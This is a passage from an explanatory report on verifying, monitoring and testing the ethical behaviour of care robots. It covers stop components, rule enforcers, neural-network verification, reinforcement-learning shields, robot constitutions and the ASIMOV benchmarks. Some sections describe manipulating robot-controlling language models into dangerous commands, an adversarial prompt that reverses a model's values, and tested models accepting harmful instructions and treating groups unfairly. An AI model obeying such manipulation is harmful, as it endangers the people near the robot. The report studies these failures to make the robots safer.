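Stopping is the usual fallback, and engineers can verify it fairly well. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety component that must stop a nuclear inspection robot when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They model-checked the component's decision. They also proved that, in a model of the software that passes on commands, a stop request replaces any speed command with zero. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time they moved an obstacle into its path.

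The proof shows only that the component eventually believes the robot has stopped. It sets no time limit, which is not good enough when a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The safety component also used the same laser scanner as the navigation software, so a faulty scanner could blind both.

Even a prompt stop can be the wrong response. Benjumea and colleagues note that their robot might halt close to a hazard. A care robot that stopped in a doorway during a fire could trap the people behind it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was also performing a normally safe manoeuvre.

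De Sanctis and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring the robot to reach a stable state before its behaviour changes. A robot carrying hot soup, for instance, should put it down before going to help someone. The 76 milliseconds do not include the time this takes, and an urgent obligation may not allow for it. Designers therefore have to decide which tasks the robot may drop at once.

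### When two obligations clash

SLEEC@run.time evaluates all its rules together, so it can return several obligations at once. The team guards against contradictions with invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. For example, the robot must never be required to open and close a door at the same time. Engineers can test the model against these invariants before deployment, but the tests can only catch contradictions that someone has described.

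The nine rules contain a less obvious clash. Suppose a patient finishes a set of exercises, feels faint and asks for food, and his smartwatch shows low glucose. The food rule requires the robot to give him an approved snack and inform a nurse. The exercise rule requires it to show him the next exercise after a minute. No sensible carer would do both, but a check for logical contradictions would not detect the clash because the robot can follow both rules.

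An invariant could forbid this combination, but it would not determine which obligation takes priority. Here the priority is easy to decide, and the designers could make the exercise rule apply only when glucose is not low. When the priority is hard to decide, the robot could ask a member of staff. That would work better in a rehabilitation centre at noon than in a private home at three in the morning, where the robot needs a default that people have agreed on beforehand.

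### Changing the rules during use

Staff can upload a new rule model to SLEEC@run.time while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software. This helps when a centre changes its policy on sharing data, or when patients want different things from a robot. De Sanctis and colleagues see this as a way to adapt the rules to individual users and groups.

Checks made on a ruleset no longer cover it once it has been edited, even if the edit seems an obvious improvement. Suppose a nurse sees the robot encouraging a patient in pain and asks for the defeater about physical problems to come first. Because of how the enforcer interprets "unless", the defeater about too few repetitions would then count only if the patient also had a physical problem. The robot would encourage only patients in pain, and never a healthy patient who stopped early.

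A safer edit would restrict the exercise rule to patients without a physical problem and add a separate rule that alerts the nurse. A tool could catch the bad edit before the upload, but only if someone had written down that the robot must never encourage a patient in pain. Rerunning every earlier check and test case on each new version would therefore be sensible, as would keeping the old version ready in case the new one does not work as intended.

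The centre also has to control who can upload rules. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one by changing a single line, and an upload channel would let anyone with access make a similar change remotely.

If a robot has five minutes to wake a patient and new rules arrive after three, its designers must also decide whether the old deadline still applies. The published experiments did not test this, because the team loaded each ruleset before its tests began.

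## Robots whose behaviour is learned

A nurse who dislikes a rule about encouraging patients can ask an engineer to find and change it. The engineer can't do the same for the neural network that judges whether a patient has stopped exercising, because none of the network's thousands or millions of numbers stands for a rule. A training program adjusted those numbers until the outputs mostly matched a set of labelled examples.

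Engineers use such learned components partly because nobody has written usable rules for some jobs, such as recognising a person on the floor from the brightness of pixels. A care robot's camera software will therefore probably be learned, even if every line of its decision layer is readable. Learned programs also tend to scale better than symbolic ones, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

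### A proved rule and a missed fall

Take again the care robot whose decision layer always calls for help when it believes that a person is on the floor and unresponsive. With a four-minute limit, the proved property is:

□((B fallen ∧ B unresponsive) → ◇≤4 call)

As before, B means "the robot believes". The symbol ◇≤4 means "within four minutes".

The woman faints behind the sofa and pulls a blanket down over herself. The fall detector scores each camera image between 0 and 1 and reports a fall if the score is above 0.6. The blanket hides most of her body, so the score is 0.4, and the robot never believes that she has fallen and continues its patrol. The left side of the formula is false, which makes the whole formula true. A run-time monitor that reads the robot's beliefs would find no violation either.

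A lower threshold would catch this fall but cause more false alarms. At one image per second, the detector scores 86,400 images a day. If it wrongly reported a fall in one in 20,000 images, the robot would raise more than four false alarms a day, and the woman would probably switch it off.

Most of the danger that remains after the decision layer is verified is in perception. Suppose the detector catches 90% of falls and the robot, as in the earlier example, recognises 95% of unresponsive people as unresponsive. With a perfect decision layer, the robot calls for help in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. With an unverified decision layer that works 99% of the time, it calls for help in 84.6%. Improving the fall detector from 90% to 95% would raise the perfect-layer figure to 90.3%, a much larger gain than the proof provides.

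### What can be proved about a neural network

Researchers can prove some things about neural networks. The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. Let x₀ be a photograph that the network f classifies correctly as c, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel value. The property is:

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j

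Testing can't establish that a neural network will correctly classify every slightly altered version of a photograph, because even a small photograph has far too many versions to try. Verification tools instead calculate the range of values that each part of the network could produce across all those versions. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network classifies them all correctly.

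These ranges are often too wide at first. For example, suppose a toy network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two internal units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its score is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and a positive score means "person". Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so a tool that treats them separately calculates a lowest possible score of −0.5 and can't prove that the score is always positive. But the two units can't both be 1. If the tool splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, one unit is zero in each half, and the score never falls below 0.5. The best current tools combine such splitting with methods that calculate tighter ranges. They also search for counterexamples, which are allowed inputs that break the property.

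An annual competition measures progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them within the time limits, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Its results on five groups of problems show what "settled" can mean:

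| Network | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice, 5 inputs | Limits on the advice in given flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same class after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Still finds the same object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
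| Indoor object recogniser | Same class after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recogniser | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The image classifier is very large for this field, although models that direct robots by language commonly have billions of parameters. The YOLO detector is the closest of the five to a fall detector, but its images are only 52 pixels square. The traffic-sign result is the most worrying, because the three networks in that group recognise between 82% and 96% of German signs in ordinary tests, yet no tool could prove any robustness property for them.

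The verification tools can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once. On a group of 200 problems about image transformers, the tool that came tenth overall proved every property, while the winner proved 123. The problem setters had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the group is a poor test of whether a tool wrongly reports properties as proved. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually output a proof that another program can check.

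Robot builders have begun to use these methods. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Researchers verified the networks that label its sonar images.

### Why distress is hard to specify

Requirements are easier to write as formulas for the aircraft network than for a fall detector, because the network's five inputs describe the aircraft's state in physical quantities. An engineer can define a dangerous situation as a range of numbers and state what the advice should be. A fall detector's inputs are pixels. Writing "whenever the image shows a person in distress, report it" as a formula would require defining the set of all images that show a person in distress, and a program that could evaluate that definition would already be a perfect distress detector.

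Local robustness avoids this difficulty by starting from photographs that people have labelled. If the network recognises the woman in one photograph, a proof can show that it also recognises her when every pixel is slightly brighter or darker. That proof would not cover the large changes a blanket makes to thousands of pixels. The camera movements in the table are around a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot crossing a kitchen moves its camera much further than that between two images. Also, if the network mislabels a photograph of a fallen woman as laundry, a tool may be able to prove that it will label every similar photograph as laundry.

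Some of the competition's problems place a second network, an image generator, in front of the one under test. In one group, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the property to be verified is that the network under test estimates roughly that distance. This is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties in this group and disproved 12.

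A similar generator could draw people lying on floors, with settings for posture, lighting and how much of the body a blanket covers. The proof would cover every picture the generator can draw within those settings. If the generator's training pictures contained no wheelchairs, the proof would probably provide little assurance about a woman lying beside her wheelchair.

### Learning ethical behaviour from rewards

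Engineers can train a robot's behaviour as well as its perception. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and gradually finds a policy (a way of choosing actions) that produces a high total reward.

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed attempts to make software that uses reinforcement learning behave ethically. They searched seven databases for work published before January 2024, found 605 candidates, and narrowed these to 62 papers by one of their counts and 48 by another. Interest had risen steadily since 2020.

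The most common method by far was to change the reward. Many teams gave the software two or more goals, such as efficiency and fairness, and trained it to balance them. Others used inverse reinforcement learning, in which the software watches an expert and infers the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Most papers did not state which moral theory they followed, and most did not state who had decided what counted as ethical.

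Most of the test settings were simple. Several had agents share food or water in a small community. In others, an agent had to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at its neighbours, or play a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts was wrong. Only two used moderately sophisticated simulations, one of a smart electricity grid and one of a financial market. Teams rarely used the same setting, and they generally compared their software with a version that had no ethics, which is easy to beat, so the results don't show which method is best. Vishwanath and colleagues also doubted that some of the examples, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes, concerned ethics.

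### Penalties, constraints and shields

The guarantees differ greatly between methods. Suppose a robot delivers lunch trays in a care home and can take the corridor or a shortcut through a resident's bedroom. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per minute. The corridor takes six minutes and the shortcut takes three.

**Reward shaping**, as the term is often used in this field, adds a penalty for the unwanted act. (Strictly, it means adding hints that speed up learning without changing which policy is best, so strict shaping could not make a robot more ethical.) With a penalty of 5 for entering the bedroom, the corridor earns 4 points and the shortcut earns 2, so the robot learns to use the corridor. If building work makes the corridor route take 11 minutes, the corridor earns −1, and a robot that continues to learn will start going through the bedroom. Even the best possible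 policy doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay out, because it will enter whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty.

**Constrained learning** separates the limit from the reward. The robot maximises its expected points subject to a condition such as "on average, no more than 0.02 intrusions per delivery", so saving time in the corridor can no longer compensate for intrusions above that limit. But the limit applies to the average, so a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day could enter one bedroom every day, always the same resident's. The guarantee also applies only to the ideal solution of the mathematical problem, which training approximates, and the robot may exceed the limit many times while it learns.

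**A shield** checks each action before the robot takes it and blocks those that could lead to a forbidden state. It must look further ahead than one move. A heavy robot that needs half a metre to stop is already in trouble when it is 20 centimetres from a person at full speed, even though it hasn't touched anyone. The shield's designers therefore work backwards. They start with W₀, the set of all states that are not forbidden, and repeatedly remove the states from which the robot could be forced out:

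Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ with at least one action whose every possible result is in Wₙ

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set W contains the states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W.

This gives the strongest guarantee of the three, since a robot that starts in W never reaches a forbidden state, however badly the learned policy behaves. It can also protect people during training. However, the guarantee requires a correct model of what each action can do, correct information about the current state, and a safe starting state. If two ghosts close in on the vegan Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor, there may be no permissible move, and the designers need a rule for choosing the least bad move.

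### Robots that take instructions in words

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cups away" and outputs movements. A second model often does the planning. Such a system learns a great deal of common sense from its training data without anyone having to write it down, but its makers can't list what it has learned.

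Google DeepMind's Gemini robots are a prominent example of robots with learned behaviour. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety measures at several levels. The model reasons about whether an action is safe before acting, and it can trigger separate low-level systems, such as collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can keep a robot's arm from hitting a child, but it can't stop the robot from handing the child a hot cup of coffee. DeepMind uses the term "semantic safety" for preventing the second kind of harm.

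### Robot constitutions

One way to restore readable rules is to give the model written principles with each request. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of such principles a constitution and describes a way to generate one largely by machine. The process starts with ordinary pictures from robots in homes and offices. A model proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator draws it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other steps merge the rules, look for situations in which a rule gives the wrong result, and amend it.

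The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on American hospital reports of injuries. The model under test receives a situation and an instruction, and must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. With a constitution, it judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the percentage of judgements that match those of human raters, so guessing scores about 50%. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

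| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from robot images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

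The last row gives the headline result of 84.3%, but most of the improvement comes from the adversarial condition. The prompt in that condition states that the model's sense of good and bad is reversed but that it must still strictly obey any constitution. This test favours constitutions, because a real attacker would be unlikely to ask the model to keep obeying one. Without a constitution, the score is low partly because the model followed the instruction to reverse its answers.

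In normal conditions, the longest constitution improved the score by only about four percentage points, and a two-line constitution improved it slightly more. Even at the best score in the table, about one judgement in nine is wrong, although many of the test cases are harder than a robot's ordinary work. The score also weights all mistakes equally, so refusing to cut a banana and agreeing to cut a finger would each count as one error.

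In a live demonstration, a model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule in its constitution that protected fragile items. Such a rule is better than none because people can read and edit it. But its effect still depends on what the model classifies as fragile, so a proof that the constitution is sound would not establish what the robot will do.

Researchers had already shown that people can manipulate language models that control robots into issuing dangerous commands. Sermanet and colleagues tested a second model that checked the first one's commands in seven driving situations. Several versions of the second model caught every dangerous command, including one that had a carefully worded prompt but no constitution. Seven situations are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the results apply only if nobody has manipulated the second model as well.

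### Newer tests

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit on the robot. They tested the leading models of September 2025 on it. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are more useful for showing where weaknesses lie than for measuring today's robots.

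The three strongest models identified the likely type of injury in a written scenario 92% of the time on average. Models were less accurate at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%. Some models were also worse at recognising risks on video than in text, with accuracy 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. Jindal and colleagues also asked the models to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human raters' in 56% of the videos.

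The models did worst on questions about the robot's own body. A typical prompt stated how much each arm could lift and asked the model to point to objects within that limit. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Small, fast models generally did worse than large ones across the benchmark, which is a problem because a robot near people often can't wait for a large model to answer. Giving the models more time to reason helped, and so did training on examples of reasoning about physical limits.

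DeepMind has since released Gemini Robotics 2 (Slashdot, *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, 30 July 2026). According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind calls its reasoning model, ER 2, its safest yet. The model is better at noticing when a person is close and halts until the area is clear. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whole systems instead of single judgements. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping when hardware fails or a person comes too near, keeping the action model away from tasks it can't do reliably, and asking for help when an instruction is unclear. These abilities are closer to what a care robot needs than a yes-or-no judgement about a written scene.

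DeepMind builds these robots and designs the tests. It has also trained some of its models on ASIMOV data, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), so a high score may partly reflect practice on similar questions. Outside tests are therefore important, especially for harms the benchmark leaves out. ASIMOV-2.0, for example, does not measure whether a model treats different groups of people differently.

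The computer scientists Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues did make that comparison, in work first released in 2024. They gave language models questions that a robot's planner might face. Some models labelled people from certain ethnic groups or with certain disabilities as untrustworthy, and models also accepted harmful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Those models are several generations old, but the test is worth repeating on each new generation, because a robot could avoid every injury in a benchmark and still serve some residents worse than others.

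### A small verified layer around a large learned one

Since nobody can verify the large model, many engineers propose putting a small verified component between it and the motors. Examples include the shield, Arkin's governor and the separate stopping component on the nuclear inspection robot. How much protection such a component provides depends on what information it needs.

| Rule | What the layer must know | Where the information comes from |
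|---|---|---|
| Move no faster than 0.5 metres per second | The robot's speed | Wheel sensors |
| Lift nothing heavier than 10 kg | The load on the arm | A force sensor, once lifting has begun |
| Do not hand a hot drink to a child | What is in the cup, and who is reaching for it | Learned perception |
| Call for help if someone has fallen and is unresponsive | Whether she has fallen, and whether she can answer | Learned perception |

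The layer can give a strong guarantee for the first two rules. If the learned model misjudges the weight of a suitcase, as the models in ASIMOV-2.0 might have done, the layer can still stop the lift. Limits on speed and force also make many other mistakes less harmful, including mistakes about people. For the last two rules, the layer can guarantee only that the robot acts correctly on what the perception software reports.

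Sermanet and colleagues sketch a more ambitious layer, an independent "safety brain" that would check every command against a constitution. They did not build it, and they stress that it would need trustworthy camera input. It could cover the hot drink as well as the suitcase. But the checker would itself be a learned model, so it would add a second check without proving that a command was safe.

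Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but safer when stacked. Stacking helps if the holes are in different places. If three safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, and their failures are independent, only one hazard in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same camera, and it misses a person in one case out of ten, all three can fail in that case. A pressure mat or a radar sensor might therefore add more safety than a third program that analyses the same images.

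A layer that works by blocking actions also can't correct a failure to act. In the example of the woman behind the sofa, the learned model proposes to continue the patrol, and the layer allows it because that action is harmless in itself. The woman comes to harm because the model never proposed a call for help.

Designers can reduce this problem by having the robot look for signs that the woman is well instead of signs that something is wrong. For example, a rule could require the robot to ask her if she is well when it has had no such sign for two hours during the day, and to call for help if she doesn't answer within five minutes. The verified layer then needs only a clock and a record of these signs. If the last sign came just before she fainted at 14:00, the robot calls for help by 16:05, even if the detector never finds her. This is a long delay, but without the rule it would have no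 limit.

This rule still depends on perception, because the robot could mistake a voice on the television for a sign that she is well and restart the clock. The robot would also wake her from naps, and the rule requires it to keep checking on her even though she may not want it to.

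## Testing whether the behaviour is ethical

A care robot may perfectly follow a rule to ask a woman every two hours whether she is well, and she may still find it unbearable. Proving that the robot follows its rule can't reveal this, so testers need another standard for what it should have done. Software engineers call such a standard an oracle; for a calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the "test oracle problem", the difficulty of defining correct behaviour when a case is ambiguous.

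Ethics has many ambiguous cases and no agreed set of correct answers. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as ethicists' verdicts or patients' reactions, and the quality of the substitute limits the quality of the test.

### Comparing the machine with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson use an "ethical Turing test", in which an ethicist and a machine each pick the better action in the same set of dilemmas. The machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, but Anderson and Anderson set no threshold.

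The test assessed principles that the program GenEth had learned, using 28 questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, of which 123 (88%) matched the machine's. The ethicists were unanimous on 17 questions, and on the other 11 the majority agreed with the machine.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates GenEth's performance. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and matched the machine on all 28 questions. The other four matched it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, so it was bound to give the intended answers to those. The test also counts all mismatches equally, so a robot that agreed with an ethicist on 27 questions but let a patient die on the 28th would score 96%.

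Anderson and Anderson think that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the result. It probably would, but a robot on a ward has to pick out those features itself. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that language models generally did better than non-experts on standard ethical vignettes, but that several did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts when these were mixed with irrelevant details.

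In another version of the test, people rate moral arguments. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated a language model's moral passages above those written by people, although they could usually tell which were which. The researchers doubted that this showed moral intelligence. A robot that left someone on the floor might still do well on such a test if it justified its decision eloquently.

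### Dilemmas as benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, argue that some dilemmas can serve as benchmarks for ethical decisions. They distinguish three types:

| Type | Example | Value as a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Moral philosophy | A surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs | Low, because ethical theories disagree |
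| Common sense | A machine can bake its user a cake or kill the user | Tests basic ethical distinctions |
| Machine ethics | A lorry can stop its driver from running people over, but hijackers could then stop it by standing in the road | Reveals which values the machine applies |

In the cake example, a program has no reason to prefer baking to killing until someone gives it one. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the machine is uncertain which action is ethical. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing three people earns 3 points if killing is right. Suppose the wrong action earns nothing and the machine assigns a probability p to killing being right. Baking then has an expected value of 1 − p and killing has one of 3p, so the machine kills if p is above 0.25. If it can first ask a companion which action is right without losing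 points, asking has an expected value of 1 + 2p, which is higher than acting at once unless p is 0 or 1. A benchmark that recorded only the final action would not distinguish a machine that had to ask from one that already had the answer.

Bjørgen and colleagues built a prototype of an online repository where researchers can share dilemmas and formal descriptions of them. They illustrate one kind of description with a car that must either hit a child who has tripped in the road or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger. They mark each action for eight features. Hitting the child harms the child and violates the passenger's autonomy. Swerving harms the passenger, violates her autonomy and damages property. A program that added up these violations, which they don't propose, would hit the child because the property damage gives swerving three violations instead of two. Two machines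 may therefore respond differently to the same dilemma only because their builders described it differently.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical a machine is. People can correct the labelling errors in common image datasets by looking at the photographs again, but they cannot check in the same way whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Philosophers use such dilemmas to probe theories, and a dilemma can serve that purpose without having a correct answer.

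Answers to dilemmas may also predict other judgements poorly. Dahl and Oftedal (2018), in *Trolly dilemmas fail to predict ethical judgment in a hypothetical vaccination context*, questioned 68 members and staff of research ethics committees. The respondents' answers about trolleys did not predict their judgements about vaccine trials, although both involve sacrificing some people for the benefit of many. A robot's answers about trolleys probably wouldn't predict much about how it treats patients either.

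LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is convincing against a single score for how ethical a machine is, but less so against tests of common sense. Testers don't need a complete moral theory to fail a robot that prefers killing its user to baking a cake. *MoralityGym* (2026), a newer benchmark for software that acts in several steps, makes its standard explicit by ranking norms. In the surgeon's case, for example, avoiding intentional killing ranks above saving many people. Anyone who disagrees with a result can dispute the ranking.

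### Review by experts and users

Designers can also show the rules to people who know the setting. De Sanctis and colleagues asked their four reviewers whether each rule for the rehabilitation robot was understandable, complete, correct and in line with the ethical concerns of the situation. Reviewers can find missing rules that a benchmark of fixed questions may not reveal.

Patients and staff can contribute knowledge that academics lack. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes DAISY, a robot-assisted system for emergency departments that suggests diagnoses and investigations to clinicians. Its developers worked with clinicians and patients from hospitals in York and Scarborough. According to the report, the open problems still include involving a wider range of stakeholders and running evaluations with real patients.

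People can also approve a rule without foreseeing what it will be like to live with. A woman might agree to a check every two hours when she reads about it and hate it by the third day. Reviewing the rules on paper can't replace a trial in her home, and neither method easily includes people with severe dementia.

### A fuzzy model of a refused medicine

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, turn expert review into a formal comparison. Their example is a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and fuzzy rules turn these ratings into a risk of physical harm:

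| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again at once.

To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi convert them into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions through rules to conclusions. They look for missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules by tracing where the tokens can go. They found none of these faults.

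For validation, domain experts write their own version of the model in the same notation, called a "validation referent". The first comparison identifies parts missing from the robot's model. The experts had included the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, which the robot's model left out. A patient with a moderately severe illness and a good mental condition is at low risk, so the original robot would accept her refusal to take the medicine. Under the experts' rules, the robot accepts only if the long-term consequences are also low, and otherwise comes back later. Dyoub and Lisi added the missing parts.

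The second comparison runs examples through the corrected model. The strength of a conclusion is the truth of its weakest condition multiplied by the confidence in the rule. In the first example, high severity is true to degree 0.9, a bad mental condition to degree 0.8, and the rule has a confidence of 0.9. The strength of "high risk" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the example passes because the experts required more than 0.7.

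In the second example, the experts expected "try again later" with a strength above 0.7. The model reached only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it failed the check. Including the confidence in the final decision rule, also 0.8, would reduce the result to about 0.51. With either figure, the model still reaches the expected action, but less strongly. The experts' own rules have the same confidences, so they would fail this check too. The fault may therefore be in the experts' numbers rather than the robot's ethics.

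The discovery of the missing factor is more persuasive, because it affects what happens to a patient. But the method can't find a factor that both the designers and the experts have overlooked. Neither version includes her reason for refusing, for instance, which may be a bad reaction to the last dose. Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the risk assessment, and the study involved no trial with patients.

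### Three tests of one handover

When a requirement is clear, testers can check it in several ways and compare the results. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) does this with BERT 2, a humanoid robot in Bristol that picks up a table leg and holds it out for a person to take. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The team required at least 95% of handovers to succeed for use in a factory and at least 60% for research.

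They used a probabilistic model checker, a physics simulator running the robot's real code, and trials in which ten volunteers attempted ten handovers each.

| | Formal model | Simulation | Human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | Almost 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After correcting the models | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88% (not repeated) |

The robot would have met the factory standard on the first formal result alone. The team looked for faults in the models because the results disagreed. The formal model left out the possibility that the robot would drop the leg, while the simulated robot dropped it far too often. In the human trials, the robot lost its grip twice, missed the person's pull seven times and misjudged the location of the hand three times.

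Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model hardly changed its result. The model let the sensors try again until they succeeded, whereas the measured errors applied to whole handovers. The team corrected this, then added the grip failures and a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulations. The final figure is the chance of avoiding all four faults:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

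The team had tuned both models to the human trials, so the close agreement at the end is less impressive than it looks. The earlier disagreements were more informative because they exposed the mistakes. Some methods also caught problems that others missed. The simulation revealed the crash, which never occurred in the human trials. Recordings of those trials showed that the robot broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 runs, which the formal model could not have detected because it did not represent speed.

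The evidence is weakest for the requirement that the robot must not let go before the person is ready. The volunteers, eight of whom had experience in robotics, were ready every time, so the trials never tested this requirement. The simulated robot passed in all 53 relevant runs, but the check relied on correct sensor readings. The corrected formal model assumed that the sensors never report that someone is ready when they are not.

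A care team could test the rule about calling for help after a fall in the same way, using a proof, simulated falls and falls staged by actors. If the robot passed all three tests, that would show that it follows the rule, but the rule itself could still be bad. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists extending the approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

### Why trials miss rare failures

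If BERT 2's software crashes in one handover in 500, the chance of no crash in 100 trials is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The lack of crashes in the human trials was therefore very weak evidence that the fault was confined to the simulator.

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

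(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, a robot's true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that its rate of failing to respond to a fall is below one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 falls without a failure. This would take about 288 years on a ward with two falls a week, or almost three years across a hundred such wards. A single failure would raise the number of falls required to about 47,000.

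Road testing has the same problem. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its maker would need to record 300 million miles without one, which is more than Waymo's entire driverless mileage up to June 2026.

Real trials are seldom independent, either. Thirty thousand falls by the same 20 residents, in the same rooms, provide little evidence of how the robot would behave in a home with different lighting. A software update can also make the earlier results irrelevant.

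Simulation is much faster. One computer could finish 30,000 runs in 24 days at the 69 seconds per run that Webster and colleagues report. But the bound would apply only to failures in simulation, and people must still test the real robot to find out how well the simulator matches it.

Someone also has to recognise each failure. This is easy when a robot crashes, but a robot that pressures a patient into taking a medicine may look successful. If reviewers notice only half of such failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. Software could judge the runs instead, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that an automated judge needs validation too and is better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

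### Whose judgement should count

The choice of ethicists for a panel can determine its verdict. Philosophers who favour consequentialism are more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save several than those who favour duties or virtues, according to *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. *Atomist or Holist* (2022) points out that scientists are expected to reach consensus on key facts, whereas moral disagreement is common even among experts.

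Another option is to ask the public. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes how three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine proposed automating ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes, even without "ground-truth principles". Voting always produces an answer, and it gives people outside the profession a say. But the majority may not bear the consequences. For example, healthy voters could decide that care robots should ignore an old woman's refusals, even though that rule would not affect the voters themselves for decades.

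Users aren't the only people who bear the consequences, so a passenger shouldn't decide alone how much danger a cyclist must accept. It seems sensible for the woman to decide how often her robot checks on her, for clinicians to judge the danger of a missed dose, and for lawmakers to decide on risks to strangers. Some cases would still be disputed, such as when someone who may be confused refuses. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) sets out grounds on which people could challenge a machine's moral decisions, which would at least let those who were not on the panel object.

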